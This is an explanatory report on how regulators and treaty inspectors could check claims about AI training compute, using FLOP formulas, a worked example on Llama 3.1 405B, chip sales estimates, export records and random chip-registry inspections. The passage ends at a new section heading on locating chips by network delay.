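# Verifying AI Training Compute from Chips, Data Centres and Hardware Records

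## Compute claims and who needs to check them

Compute verification means checking claims about how much computation a company or state has used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. The need for it is recent. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have attached duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and some researchers have drafted treaties that would forbid training above a limit. Enforcing such rules requires someone to check how much computation a developer used, but so far that figure comes mostly from the developer.

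### Chips, operations and physical traces

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. A training run is one such process, whether it builds a model from scratch or adjusts an existing one. Inference means running the finished model to produce text, images or code, and it doesn't change the parameters.

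Both kinds of work consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding. A single multiplication or addition of numbers that can have a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it, under some stated rule about what counts. This total is easy to confuse with speed, which is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

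AI chips are data-centre processors that perform enormous numbers of floating-point operations in parallel. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives its peak speed as 989 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) for 16-bit numbers. The paper measures any mixture of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined speed.

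Even at that speed, a single H100 would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations, the most important compute threshold in European law. To finish in 100 days, with chips averaging half their peak speed, a developer would need roughly 2,300 H100s. Performing 10^26 operations in the same time would take roughly 23,000, which would draw about 16 megawatts at their rated maximum of 700 watts each, excluding cooling.

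A large training run is hard to hide because it needs chips from a supplier, a building and a grid connection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that gives the view of independent scientists and not of the UN, makes this its main argument for checking computation rather than the other ingredients of AI. Hardware is physical and can be counted, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. A single company, TSMC in Taiwan, also makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

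Smaller data centres are harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their footprint and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. They call the prospects of detection unclear at 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. These are judgements and do not rest on a test search for such sites.

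### Four kinds of claim

A compute claim is a statement about how much computation an operator used, or did not use, for AI training. The operator is the company or state under scrutiny, and the verifier is whoever does the checking: a regulator, an inspector or a rival government. An operator might make any of these claims:

- "This model used 3 × 10^24 FLOP."
- "None of our training runs exceeded 10^24 FLOP."
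- "These chips did only inference."
- "We own no other chips."

A claim about the compute used to train one model is the easiest to support. The operator can produce the number of chips and the hours they ran, and separately the size of the model and of its training data. Each pair yields an estimate of the total compute, and the verifier can see whether the two agree. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission, includes this kind of comparison among the possible checks. However, records are much better at showing that certain operations went into a model than at showing that no others did, so "this model used at least X" is easier to support than "this model used only X".

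The claim "none of our runs exceeded X" covers every run, including any that the operator never declared, so a verifier can't confirm it by checking only the declared runs, however precisely. To prove it, the operator would have to account for the working time of every chip that could have contributed and show that no part of that time adds up to a run above X.

The claim "these chips did only inference" is narrower, since it concerns a known set of machines. But it also covers all of their time, so a short spell of training in a year of inference would make it false. Training and inference run on the same chips and use the same arithmetic, so a verifier who knows only that a chip was present and busy cannot tell which it was doing.

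The hardest of the four claims to verify is "we own no other chips". Inspecting a declared building cannot establish it, because the other chips could be in another building. The verifier needs information from other sources, such as manufacturing and sales records, satellite images, electricity consumption or informants. An operator that cannot show it has no other chips also cannot show that none of its runs exceeded the limit, however complete its account of the chips it has declared. For all three negative claims, the best a verifier can do is search for a counterexample and have good grounds for thinking the search was thorough.

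### Where the thresholds come from

The European Union's AI Act defines general-purpose models only in general terms. To help decide which models the Act's rules for them cover, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding on providers, add an indicative criterion of training compute above 10^23 FLOP in a model that can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP. The Act itself sets a higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and so presents systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. It can contest the presumption, but it carries the burden of proof, and the duties continue while the Commission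 considers its argument.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will cross. Because developers allocate their chips well in advance, the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run begins. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits and describes how the provider arrived at it. The provider may choose any method it believes is accurate to within 30%. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith therefore need not notify yet, even though an error within that margin could put the true figure at 1.04 × 10^25. It must still track its actual usage and notify the Commission if the total crosses the threshold.

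So European law mostly calls for claims about single models. The exception is when a provider never notifies the Commission, which in effect claims that none of its models crossed the threshold. If the Commission finds that one did, it can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider.

In the United States the threshold is 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models above that level. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the threshold remains in state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

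The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much stricter, and it is only a proposal. Its authors accept that the political will for it does not exist. They want to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities until it is safe to do so, and they would have the United States and China lead a coalition that:

- bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP;
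- bans further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that already exist;
- requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP;
- requires states to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and to keep it in a facility open to inspection.

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took an estimated 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the threshold of the proposed ban.

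The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore train small models freely, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow. The drawback of this design is that it relies on claims that are difficult to verify. Each government would be telling the others that it has no undeclared clusters above the size limit, that no run on its territory exceeded the training limit, and that the chips in its declared facilities did only permitted work.

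### What the European Commission can demand

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can now request information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

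The power to request information is broad. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, it covers the documents a provider must keep and "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing compliance. On a plain reading, that would include the chip counts and running times behind a reported FLOP figure. For evaluations, the European Commission's *Article 92* summary describes access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. These powers cover documents, code and the model, but not counting chips in a data centre. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a power to inspect premises, but it belongs to the AI Office's supervision of AI systems, such as products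 that a provider builds on its own model.

The Commission first used these powers within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The requests followed several incidents in which AI models had hacked outside organisations. According to Mondaq, one set of questions covered safety and security, independent evaluation, and the monitoring of models after release. The other, sent to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, covered those summaries and copyright. On this account, neither set covered training compute. The Commission appears to have the authority to test a provider's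 FLOP figure, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

### A regulator at home and a rival abroad

The AI Office is better placed than a treaty inspector to check compute claims. It can order a provider to answer questions and fine the provider for a misleading reply. Insiders can also report to it confidentially through the whistleblower tool announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A company that wants to understate its training compute has to keep the false figure consistent with its chip purchases, its cloud bills and what its engineers remember, and any of those engineers may leave on bad terms. The regulator can deter false claims without seeing everything, as long as it has a decent chance of catching them and the penalty is large enough to make lying not worth the risk.

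The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, so the chips may be in a country where the Commission has no authority. The AI Office may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

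Between rival states, most of these advantages disappear. The suspected state produces the records and can forge them, and the engineers who might contradict them live under its laws. No outside court can fine a great power for a false declaration. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they think voluntary declarations would not be enough. Their draft lets both countries verify independently, with inspectors present at training sites and short-notice inspections elsewhere.

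The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists what it would take for equipment to make up for the missing trust: hardware that detects tampering, joint audits to rule out secret backdoors, and a supply chain secure enough that nobody can alter or divert chips on the way to the data centre. The Board also reports that some experts think hardware that could verify claims between states would cost tens of millions of dollars and take two years to reach production at scale, while others think it is impossible. Disclosure also carries a political risk, because a state that reveals the location and capacity of its chips may give away other secrets.

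In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, given a serious effort. One such scheme would need special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres, plus a separate facility that both sides have checked and that can process sensitive records without exposing them. Neither is in place today. Their conclusion is not wholly independent of the Board's, since Harack, Trager and two of their co-authors took part in the expert discussion behind the Board's brief.

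The same piece of evidence can therefore be worth a great deal in one setting and little in the other. A cloud provider's invoice may settle a question for a regulator who can prosecute forgery, while a rival state would treat it as one more document from the other side. The steps from hardware to a compute claim are the same for both. The number of chips, their speed and their running time put a ceiling on the operations an operator could have performed, and it takes knowledge of the work itself to say how much of that was training, and for what. A verifier has to answer five questions:

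1. How many chips does the operator have?
2. How fast can they work?
3. How long did they run?
4. What were they doing?
5. Which model was it for?

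## Converting chips and running time into training compute

Analysts can estimate a model's training compute from the hardware used to train it or from the model and its data. Comparing the two estimates requires a formula for each, and each formula needs at least one figure that outsiders rarely see.

### The hardware formula

A chip's data sheet gives its peak speed. Multiplying that speed by the number of chips and the number of seconds they ran gives the most operations a cluster could have performed. Real training runs fall well short of this, so the formula has a fourth term:

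training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves in useful model operations. An H100 that works for an hour at 40% utilisation performs 989 × 10^12 × 3,600 × 0.4 operations, or about 1.4 × 10^18. Developers often report chips and time together as chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour). If the number of chips changes during a run, the European Commission's guidelines tell the provider to apply the formula to each period and add up the results. If the chips are of different types, the provider uses the average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type.

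Utilisation stays below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, or for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. In its method notes, *Estimation*, the research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs.

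These ranges are based on few public figures. Epoch AI's older guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, lists reported utilisation from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Epoch AI later analysed why training compute has grown, but had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. Those estimates rose by about 10% a year.

### The model formula

The second method counts operations from the model itself. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies nearly every parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum. Epoch AI counts that multiplication and addition as two operations, as chip makers do when calculating peak speed. Running one token forward through a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N operations.

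Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so that the error shrinks. A model consists of layers, and in this pass the computer does two calculations for each layer. One finds how much each of the layer's own parameters contributed to the error, and the other carries the error back to the layer before. Each costs about as much as the forward pass, so together they take about 4N operations. The change to the parameters itself adds little, because the computer makes it only once for a large batch of tokens. That brings the total to 6N per token:

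training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters that process a token count as active for it. Tokens count each time the model trains on them. One model in the guidelines' annex went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the European Commission treats as about 10 trillion training tokens. Parameters that the developer has frozen need about four operations per token instead of six, because the developer doesn't have to calculate how to change them.

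The formula leaves out attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to others in the same text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. Erben and colleagues checked how much this omission matters for Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Most of that model's training examples were about 8,000 tokens long. For a model trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens, a verifier would need the detailed count.

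The two formulas need different information, and the operator controls some of it more tightly than the rest:

| Input | Where a verifier can look | Does it depend on the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Sales records, cloud provider, inspection | Partly |
| Peak speed | Manufacturer's data sheet | No, once the chip type and number format are known |
| Running time | Cloud bills, cluster logs | Less if the operator rents its chips |
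| Utilisation | Training logs | Almost entirely |
| Active parameters | Model files, design documents | Less if the developer publishes the model |
| Training tokens | Training logs, data records | Almost entirely |

Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as the main one for regulation, partly because developers guard their model designs and data sizes more closely than their chip usage. Epoch AI prefers to count operations because it works from public documents and usually has to guess the utilisation, whereas a regulator can demand the logs.

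### Llama 3.1 405B, worked both ways

Meta published enough about this model for anyone to try both methods. Lockwood's *Llama 3.1*, a set of notes on Meta's technical paper, lists 15.6 trillion training tokens. The model formula therefore gives 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100-hours. Meta trained in a 16-bit format, and at the H100's peak speed for that format those hours would yield 1.10 × 10^26 operations. Dividing the first result by this figure gives the utilisation that reconciles the two, about 35%. With the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, the utilisation is 37%.

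Both values fall inside the usual range but slightly below the utilisation Meta reported, which aarnphm's notes on the technical paper give as 38% to 43%. Such figures normally describe chips while training is running, whereas the model card counts all the chip time that training required. Restarts and idle time might explain the gap.

The same arithmetic can show that a declaration is false. Suppose Meta had declared the same model and data but only 10 million H100-hours. The implied utilisation would be 106%, which is impossible, so either the declared chip-hours would be too low or the figures for the model and data too high. The operator would need to explain anything above about 60%. A very low figure, say 5%, would also need explaining. It could mean that the training software was poor, the chips spent most of their time on something else, or the operator had understated the size of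 the model or its data.

The check cannot detect small errors. The model card also gives 39.3 million H100-hours as the total for three Llama 3.1 models. Using that total for the 405B model alone would overstate its chip-hours by 27%, but the implied utilisation would also be 27%, which is still plausible.

One of the worked examples in the European Commission's guidelines looks odd under this test. Model H, an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, took 370,000 H100-hours to train. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the model formula, a model that small would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to use so much compute, three times the annex's highest token count of 36 trillion. The annex gives no count for Model H, but even 36 trillion tokens would imply only 16% utilisation. Perhaps the chips ran inefficiently, or perhaps they did work that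 the model formula leaves out, such as running a larger model to teach the small one. Either explanation could be innocent, but the assumed 50% may have made the estimate several times too high, and this shows up only when the estimate is compared with the model's size.

A verifier also needs to know where an operator's utilisation figure came from, because engineers usually calculate it from the model's operation count. In NVIDIA's benchmark instructions for Llama 3.1 405B, utilisation is the number of model operations in one training step divided by the product of the step's length, the number of chips and their peak speed. If the operator puts that figure into the hardware formula, the chips, peak speed and time cancel out and leave the model formula, so the two estimates agree even if the chip count is false. The comparison is a useful test only if the chip-hours come from another source,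 such as a cloud provider's allocation records, and the verifier works out the utilisation instead of accepting the operator's figure.

### How closely the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers disclosed enough information for both. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A regression of one on the other had an R² of 0.897, where 1 means every model falls exactly on the fitted line.

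The R² would be high even if the two estimates often disagreed by a factor of two on a single model, because the models differ in size by orders of magnitude. The average and spread of the gaps are more useful to a verifier. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the methods never differed by more than a factor of two, but in their own sample a factor of two is less than one standard deviation above the average, so some of the gaps were probably larger. The sample also consists of developers who chose to publish their figures, so it measures honest error and can't show how often the comparison would catch a false declaration.

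Even honest errors cause problems near a legal threshold. The average gap between the two methods is larger than the 30% error margin in the guidelines. One method could put a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the other at 1.1 × 10^25, on opposite sides of the European threshold for systemic risk. Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both estimates and apply the threshold to their geometric mean. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, each is within about 18% of that mean. The rule is clear and hard to dispute, but averaging doesn't help much if one estimate is badly wrong.

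Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, which seems too lenient. A provider could declare 8 × 10^24 FLOP based on its model figures while its chip records implied 5 × 10^25, a gap of only about a factor of six. A verifier would do better to ask questions when the gap reaches a factor of two or three, and to act without further explanation only when it exceeds a factor of ten.

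### Other sources of error

The number format can change the result by a factor of two. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in an 8-bit format, twice the 16-bit figure. European rules count operations equally in every format, so the same chip-hours can produce twice as much training compute in 8-bit arithmetic. A verifier who wrongly assumed that Meta had used 8-bit arithmetic for Llama 3.1 405B would have found an implied utilisation of 17%. Some runs switch formats partway through, and the hardware formula then needs a separate peak speed for each phase. Data sheets may also list a higher speed for sparse models, in which some parameters are zero in a fixed pattern and the chip can skip those zeros. A verifier should use that speed only if the developer trained the model with this kind of sparsity.

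Much smaller formats make it harder to define an operation. BitNet, an experimental design, replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the model formula might fall to as little as 0.16 for such a model, but they get that number by dividing 6 by the energy saving. Their own annex recommends counting all operations equally regardless of precision, as the Commission does. Under that rule, the coefficient should depend on how many operations remain, not on how much energy they use.

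Software profilers can miscount operations. Some count a multiplication and its addition as one operation, which halves the total, and others skip operations they don't recognise. Epoch AI found that profilers could be very inaccurate and advises caution with their results.

The hardware method has trouble when two jobs run on the same chip at once, because standard monitoring cannot separate their use of it. Erben and colleagues think this is rare in the largest training runs. When it happens, they recommend using the chip's peak speed for the smallest number format in use, which may overstate the total but is unlikely to understate it.

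Hardware failures are frequent in large clusters but seem to reduce utilisation only slightly. A cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every 30 minutes. During Meta's Llama 3 training, failures occurred every three hours and lowered utilisation by an estimated 1%. Failures also make the records messy, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of asking for a log from every chip.

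An outsider's errors can add up to far more than a factor of two. Epoch AI gives each of its estimates a 90% confidence range. That range is a factor of 3 either way when developers report the main details, and it can be as narrow when only utilisation has to be guessed. For OpenAI's GPT-4, where the chips and training time come from second-hand reports, the range is a factor of 31.

### Which operations count

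Someone has to decide which operations belong to a model before anyone can add them up. For the systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test. They would include a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the current state of the model. The two approaches agree on most of an ordinary training run and differ at the edges:

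| Type of computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data (training examples that a model generated) | Count it, including discarded samples, unless the data are public | Leave it out if other models could reuse the data |
| Discarded experiments | Leave them out if they helped only through what people learned | Leave them out |
| Reinforcement learning | Count it, under the general rule | Count it, including the attempts that the model generates |
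| Auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | Leave out the compute used to train them | Count their training only if the two models train each other |
| Merged models | Count the training behind the combined parameters | Count shared training once, then add what is unique to each model |

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can greatly increase a training run's total. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the generation of all 100. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, where N is the model's number of parameters, and training on a token takes about 6N. At that rejection rate, a model that generates its own training data uses about 20N operations on generation for every 6N on training, so the total is more than four times what it would be if generation didn't count.

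Erben and colleagues give practical reasons for not counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. A developer can store the data and train other models on it, rejection rates vary too much to set a standard compute figure per sample, and an auditor can't easily tell which text in a dataset came from a model. But they acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission followed the recital but exempted public synthetic data, which a provider might not be able to tell apart from the rest of the web.

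In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Generating the attempts can take far more computation than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, spent about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP on choosing each move and about 10^11 on learning from it. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves depended on the program's ability at the time and would have been of little use for training another program. A verifier who looked only at the training step would miss more than 99% of the computation. The hardware formula counts all of this computation if it ran on the operator's own chips, but excludes any the operator obtained by querying another company's model over the internet.

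The gap for auxiliary models is usually small. The Allen Institute for AI used a second copy of its 405-billion-parameter Tülu model as a reference while training the first to give preferred answers. That stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the total. Erben and colleagues would let providers leave out minor techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, so that providers don't have to track them.

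When a developer combines finished models, the training compute total can differ by a factor of ten depending on the counting rule. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that assembles ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a single mixture-of-experts model. They suggest counting only the largest, which gives 10^25 FLOP, arguing that combining models doesn't add their abilities together. They concede that developers could exploit this rule, though they know of no evidence that any do. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train pre-existing parameters counts when a provider builds them into a new model, so the total would be 10^26 FLOP.

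The guidelines exclude some of the chips' work from the official total, including tests, safety evaluations and recomputation. In recomputation, chips repeat part of the forward pass because storing the earlier results would take too much memory. Repeating the whole pass would raise the actual work from six operations per parameter to eight, but the official figure would stay at six. An honest operator's chips will therefore usually have done more work than the operator declares, and a verifier has to ask what the remaining chip time was used for.

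### From a formula to a ceiling

A verifier who knows nothing about an operator's models can still estimate the most compute that training them could have used, by assuming a utilisation and applying the hardware formula to the operator's chips. The table assumes H100s at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. The first two cluster sizes match the clusters used to train DeepSeek-V3 (on a variant of the H100) and Llama 3.1 405B, and the third matches the cluster xAI switched on in Memphis in July 2024.

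| H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Time to pass 10^25 FLOP | Time to pass 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 143 days | 3.9 years |
| 16,384 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 18 days | 179 days |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

These totals are realistic estimates, which an operator might exceed by achieving more than 40% utilisation. To calculate a strict limit, the verifier assumes 100% utilisation and the fastest number format suitable for training. With 8-bit arithmetic, the 100,000 chips could perform at most 1.5 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, five times the figure in the table. Unlike these estimates, the strict limit can support a claim that an operator did not cross a threshold, because it doesn't rely on the operator's account of its efficiency.

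The strict limit, which assumes that chips run at full speed, is low enough to rule out crossing the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP only for small operators. Large training runs usually last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues report a view that they are unlikely ever to exceed a year. About 160 H100s at full 8-bit speed could reach the threshold in a year, so an operator with fewer H100s could not have crossed it in that time on its own hardware. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, reaching it in a year would take about 800 H100s.

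Any limit stated as a number of chips also goes out of date. Epoch AI estimates that, for the largest training runs since 2018, hardware speed has grown by about 40% a year, the number of chips by about 70% and the length of the run by about 50%. A verifier would have to recalculate the limit for each new generation of chips.

For a large operator, the ceiling is so high that it rules out very little. It also covers everything the fleet did, so the 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in the table could be a single training run, thirty runs of about 10^25 each, or three months of answering users' questions. The ceiling holds only for the chips the verifier has counted.

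## Counting and locating the chips

A verifier can count an operator's chips by using production and sales figures to work out who has them, or by visiting data centres to check what is installed. Sales figures cover the whole market but are too rough to reveal a few thousand missing chips. Inspections are precise but cover only the sites and chips the verifier already knows about.

### From factory to rack

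An AI chip begins on a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory prints many chips at once. Another plant then packages the chip with fast memory. Output at each stage limits how many finished chips can exist, and Epoch AI estimates how much wafer capacity, packaging and memory the leading chip designers use. These figures can't show who received the chips, but they are valuable to a verifier because every chip, declared or not, has to be made in a factory.

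After that the route varies. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how Nvidia's chips reach their users. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and others through distributors. There are only a few large distributors, but they usually sell to resellers, most of them small firms scattered around the world. The records change along the way:

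| Step | Record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Output of wafers, packaging and memory | Who received the chips |
| Maker's sale | Revenue, invoices, purchase orders | Later resales |
| Export | Licence, shipment filing, buyer's statement of intended use | Whether the chips stayed where they were sent |
| Distributor or reseller | Shipping documents, warehouse logs | Sales by firms that keep poor records or won't share them |
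| Data centre | Serial numbers, inventory logs | Chips kept somewhere else |

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls. Exporters must file the details of a shipment electronically before it leaves, and BIS can read those filings. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that exports of high-end AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have needed a licence since 19 November 2026, unless the buyer is a US company or its subsidiary. The licence applications give BIS a record of who plans to buy chips in those countries and how many.

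Avellar and Grunewald suggest following a random sample of chips through all these documents, but rate the method's effectiveness as low. Documents can be false, and shell companies can hide the real buyer. The trail also gets weaker after the first resale. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's actions only if they knew it planned to divert the chips, although they must ask questions if there are warning signs. Following a chip further usually means getting records from a foreign company, which may require its government's help.

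### Turning revenue into chips

Nvidia rarely says how many chips it has sold, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue between chip types, using the company's comments to investors, and divides by an estimated price:

chips sold ≈ revenue from that chip type ÷ average price

The price is the main source of error. For the H100 and its successor the H200, together called Hopper, Epoch AI assumes an average price of $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. At those prices, $10 billion of revenue could represent 333,000 to 455,000 chips.

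Epoch AI's model can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. Because the errors are in opposite directions, the combined total is only 2% off. That is a good result for a model built from financial reports, but the Blackwell error alone amounts to 460,000 chips.

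Estimating how many chips each company owns adds more guesswork. Nvidia says its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides this half among them using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. For 2025 it puts Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at 21%, Meta's at about 13%, and Amazon's and Google's at about 9% each. The evidence for any one company can be limited. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year. The research firm Omdia later estimated that it had bought 224,000, but Meta never confirmed a figure.

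Some chips can't be counted from ordinary sales. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and gets them through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI infers how many there are from Broadcom's revenue and an estimate of its production costs and profit margin.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to 8 January 2026. The total has probably grown a great deal since then, given Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the total. The other 29%, more than 4 million H100-equivalents, belonged to smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms and many other owners. A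 verifier would most need a full breakdown of this group, but Epoch AI does not have one.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most leading AI developers rent the chips they train on, so even a perfect list of owners wouldn't show how many chips a particular developer used to train its models.

### Registries and random checks

A chip registry would replace these estimates with a list of serial numbers, each with an owner and, ideally, a site. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create one for exported chips and, where other governments cooperate, for chips later re-exported. An inspector could then visit a data centre and look for the listed chips.

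Nobody has to check every chip. Suppose a share q of the listed chips is missing. A check on a chip chosen at random finds that chip in place with probability 1 − q, and n checks all do so with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1% of the chips are missing, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share missing and hardly at all on the length of the list, unless the list is short. With 1,000 chips on the list and 10 missing, about 260 checks give the same chance.

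| Share missing | Missing from a list of 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 |

The formula assumes the verifier picks the chips and the operator can't predict which ones. It also assumes the checks are independent, but chips usually sit in servers of eight, or racks of 72, and tend to go missing together. If whole servers are missing, the verifier learns little more from checking all eight chips in a server than from checking one. It would be better to check one chip in each of 299 servers.

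A missing chip may also have an innocent explanation. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. If the registry were a year out of date and the operator replaced chips at that rate, a verifier making 299 checks would find at least one replaced chip about 74% of the time. The registry therefore has to record replacements promptly, or the verifier has to allow a few discrepancies before declaring a violation.

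Inspectors also need to check more than the serial number on a box. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present and making sure the equipment works. Attestation is a stronger check because it requires a powered-on chip to sign a message with a secret key stored inside it, which a replica doesn't have.

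Because visits are expensive, inspectors can instead use live video, with staff carrying the camera to whichever rack the inspector names, but software can now fabricate convincing video. Avellar and Grunewald make a more unusual proposal, in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Chips that arrive by the deadline were probably already in the country. Owners already remove faulty chips, so the extra work would be modest, though embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake. The proposal also depends on a US agency having authority over the owner, which a treaty inspector in a rival state would lack.

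None of these checks can find chips that were never on the list. The formula gives the chance of noticing that a listed chip is missing, so an operator with 100,000 registered chips and 20,000 unregistered ones would pass every check. An inspector can partly make up for this by picking chips at random from the racks and looking them up in the registry. That would expose unregistered chips in the same building, though not elsewhere.

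The International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because it relied heavily on inspections of declared facilities. It has since drawn on a much wider range of information about each country.

### Locating a chip by network delay

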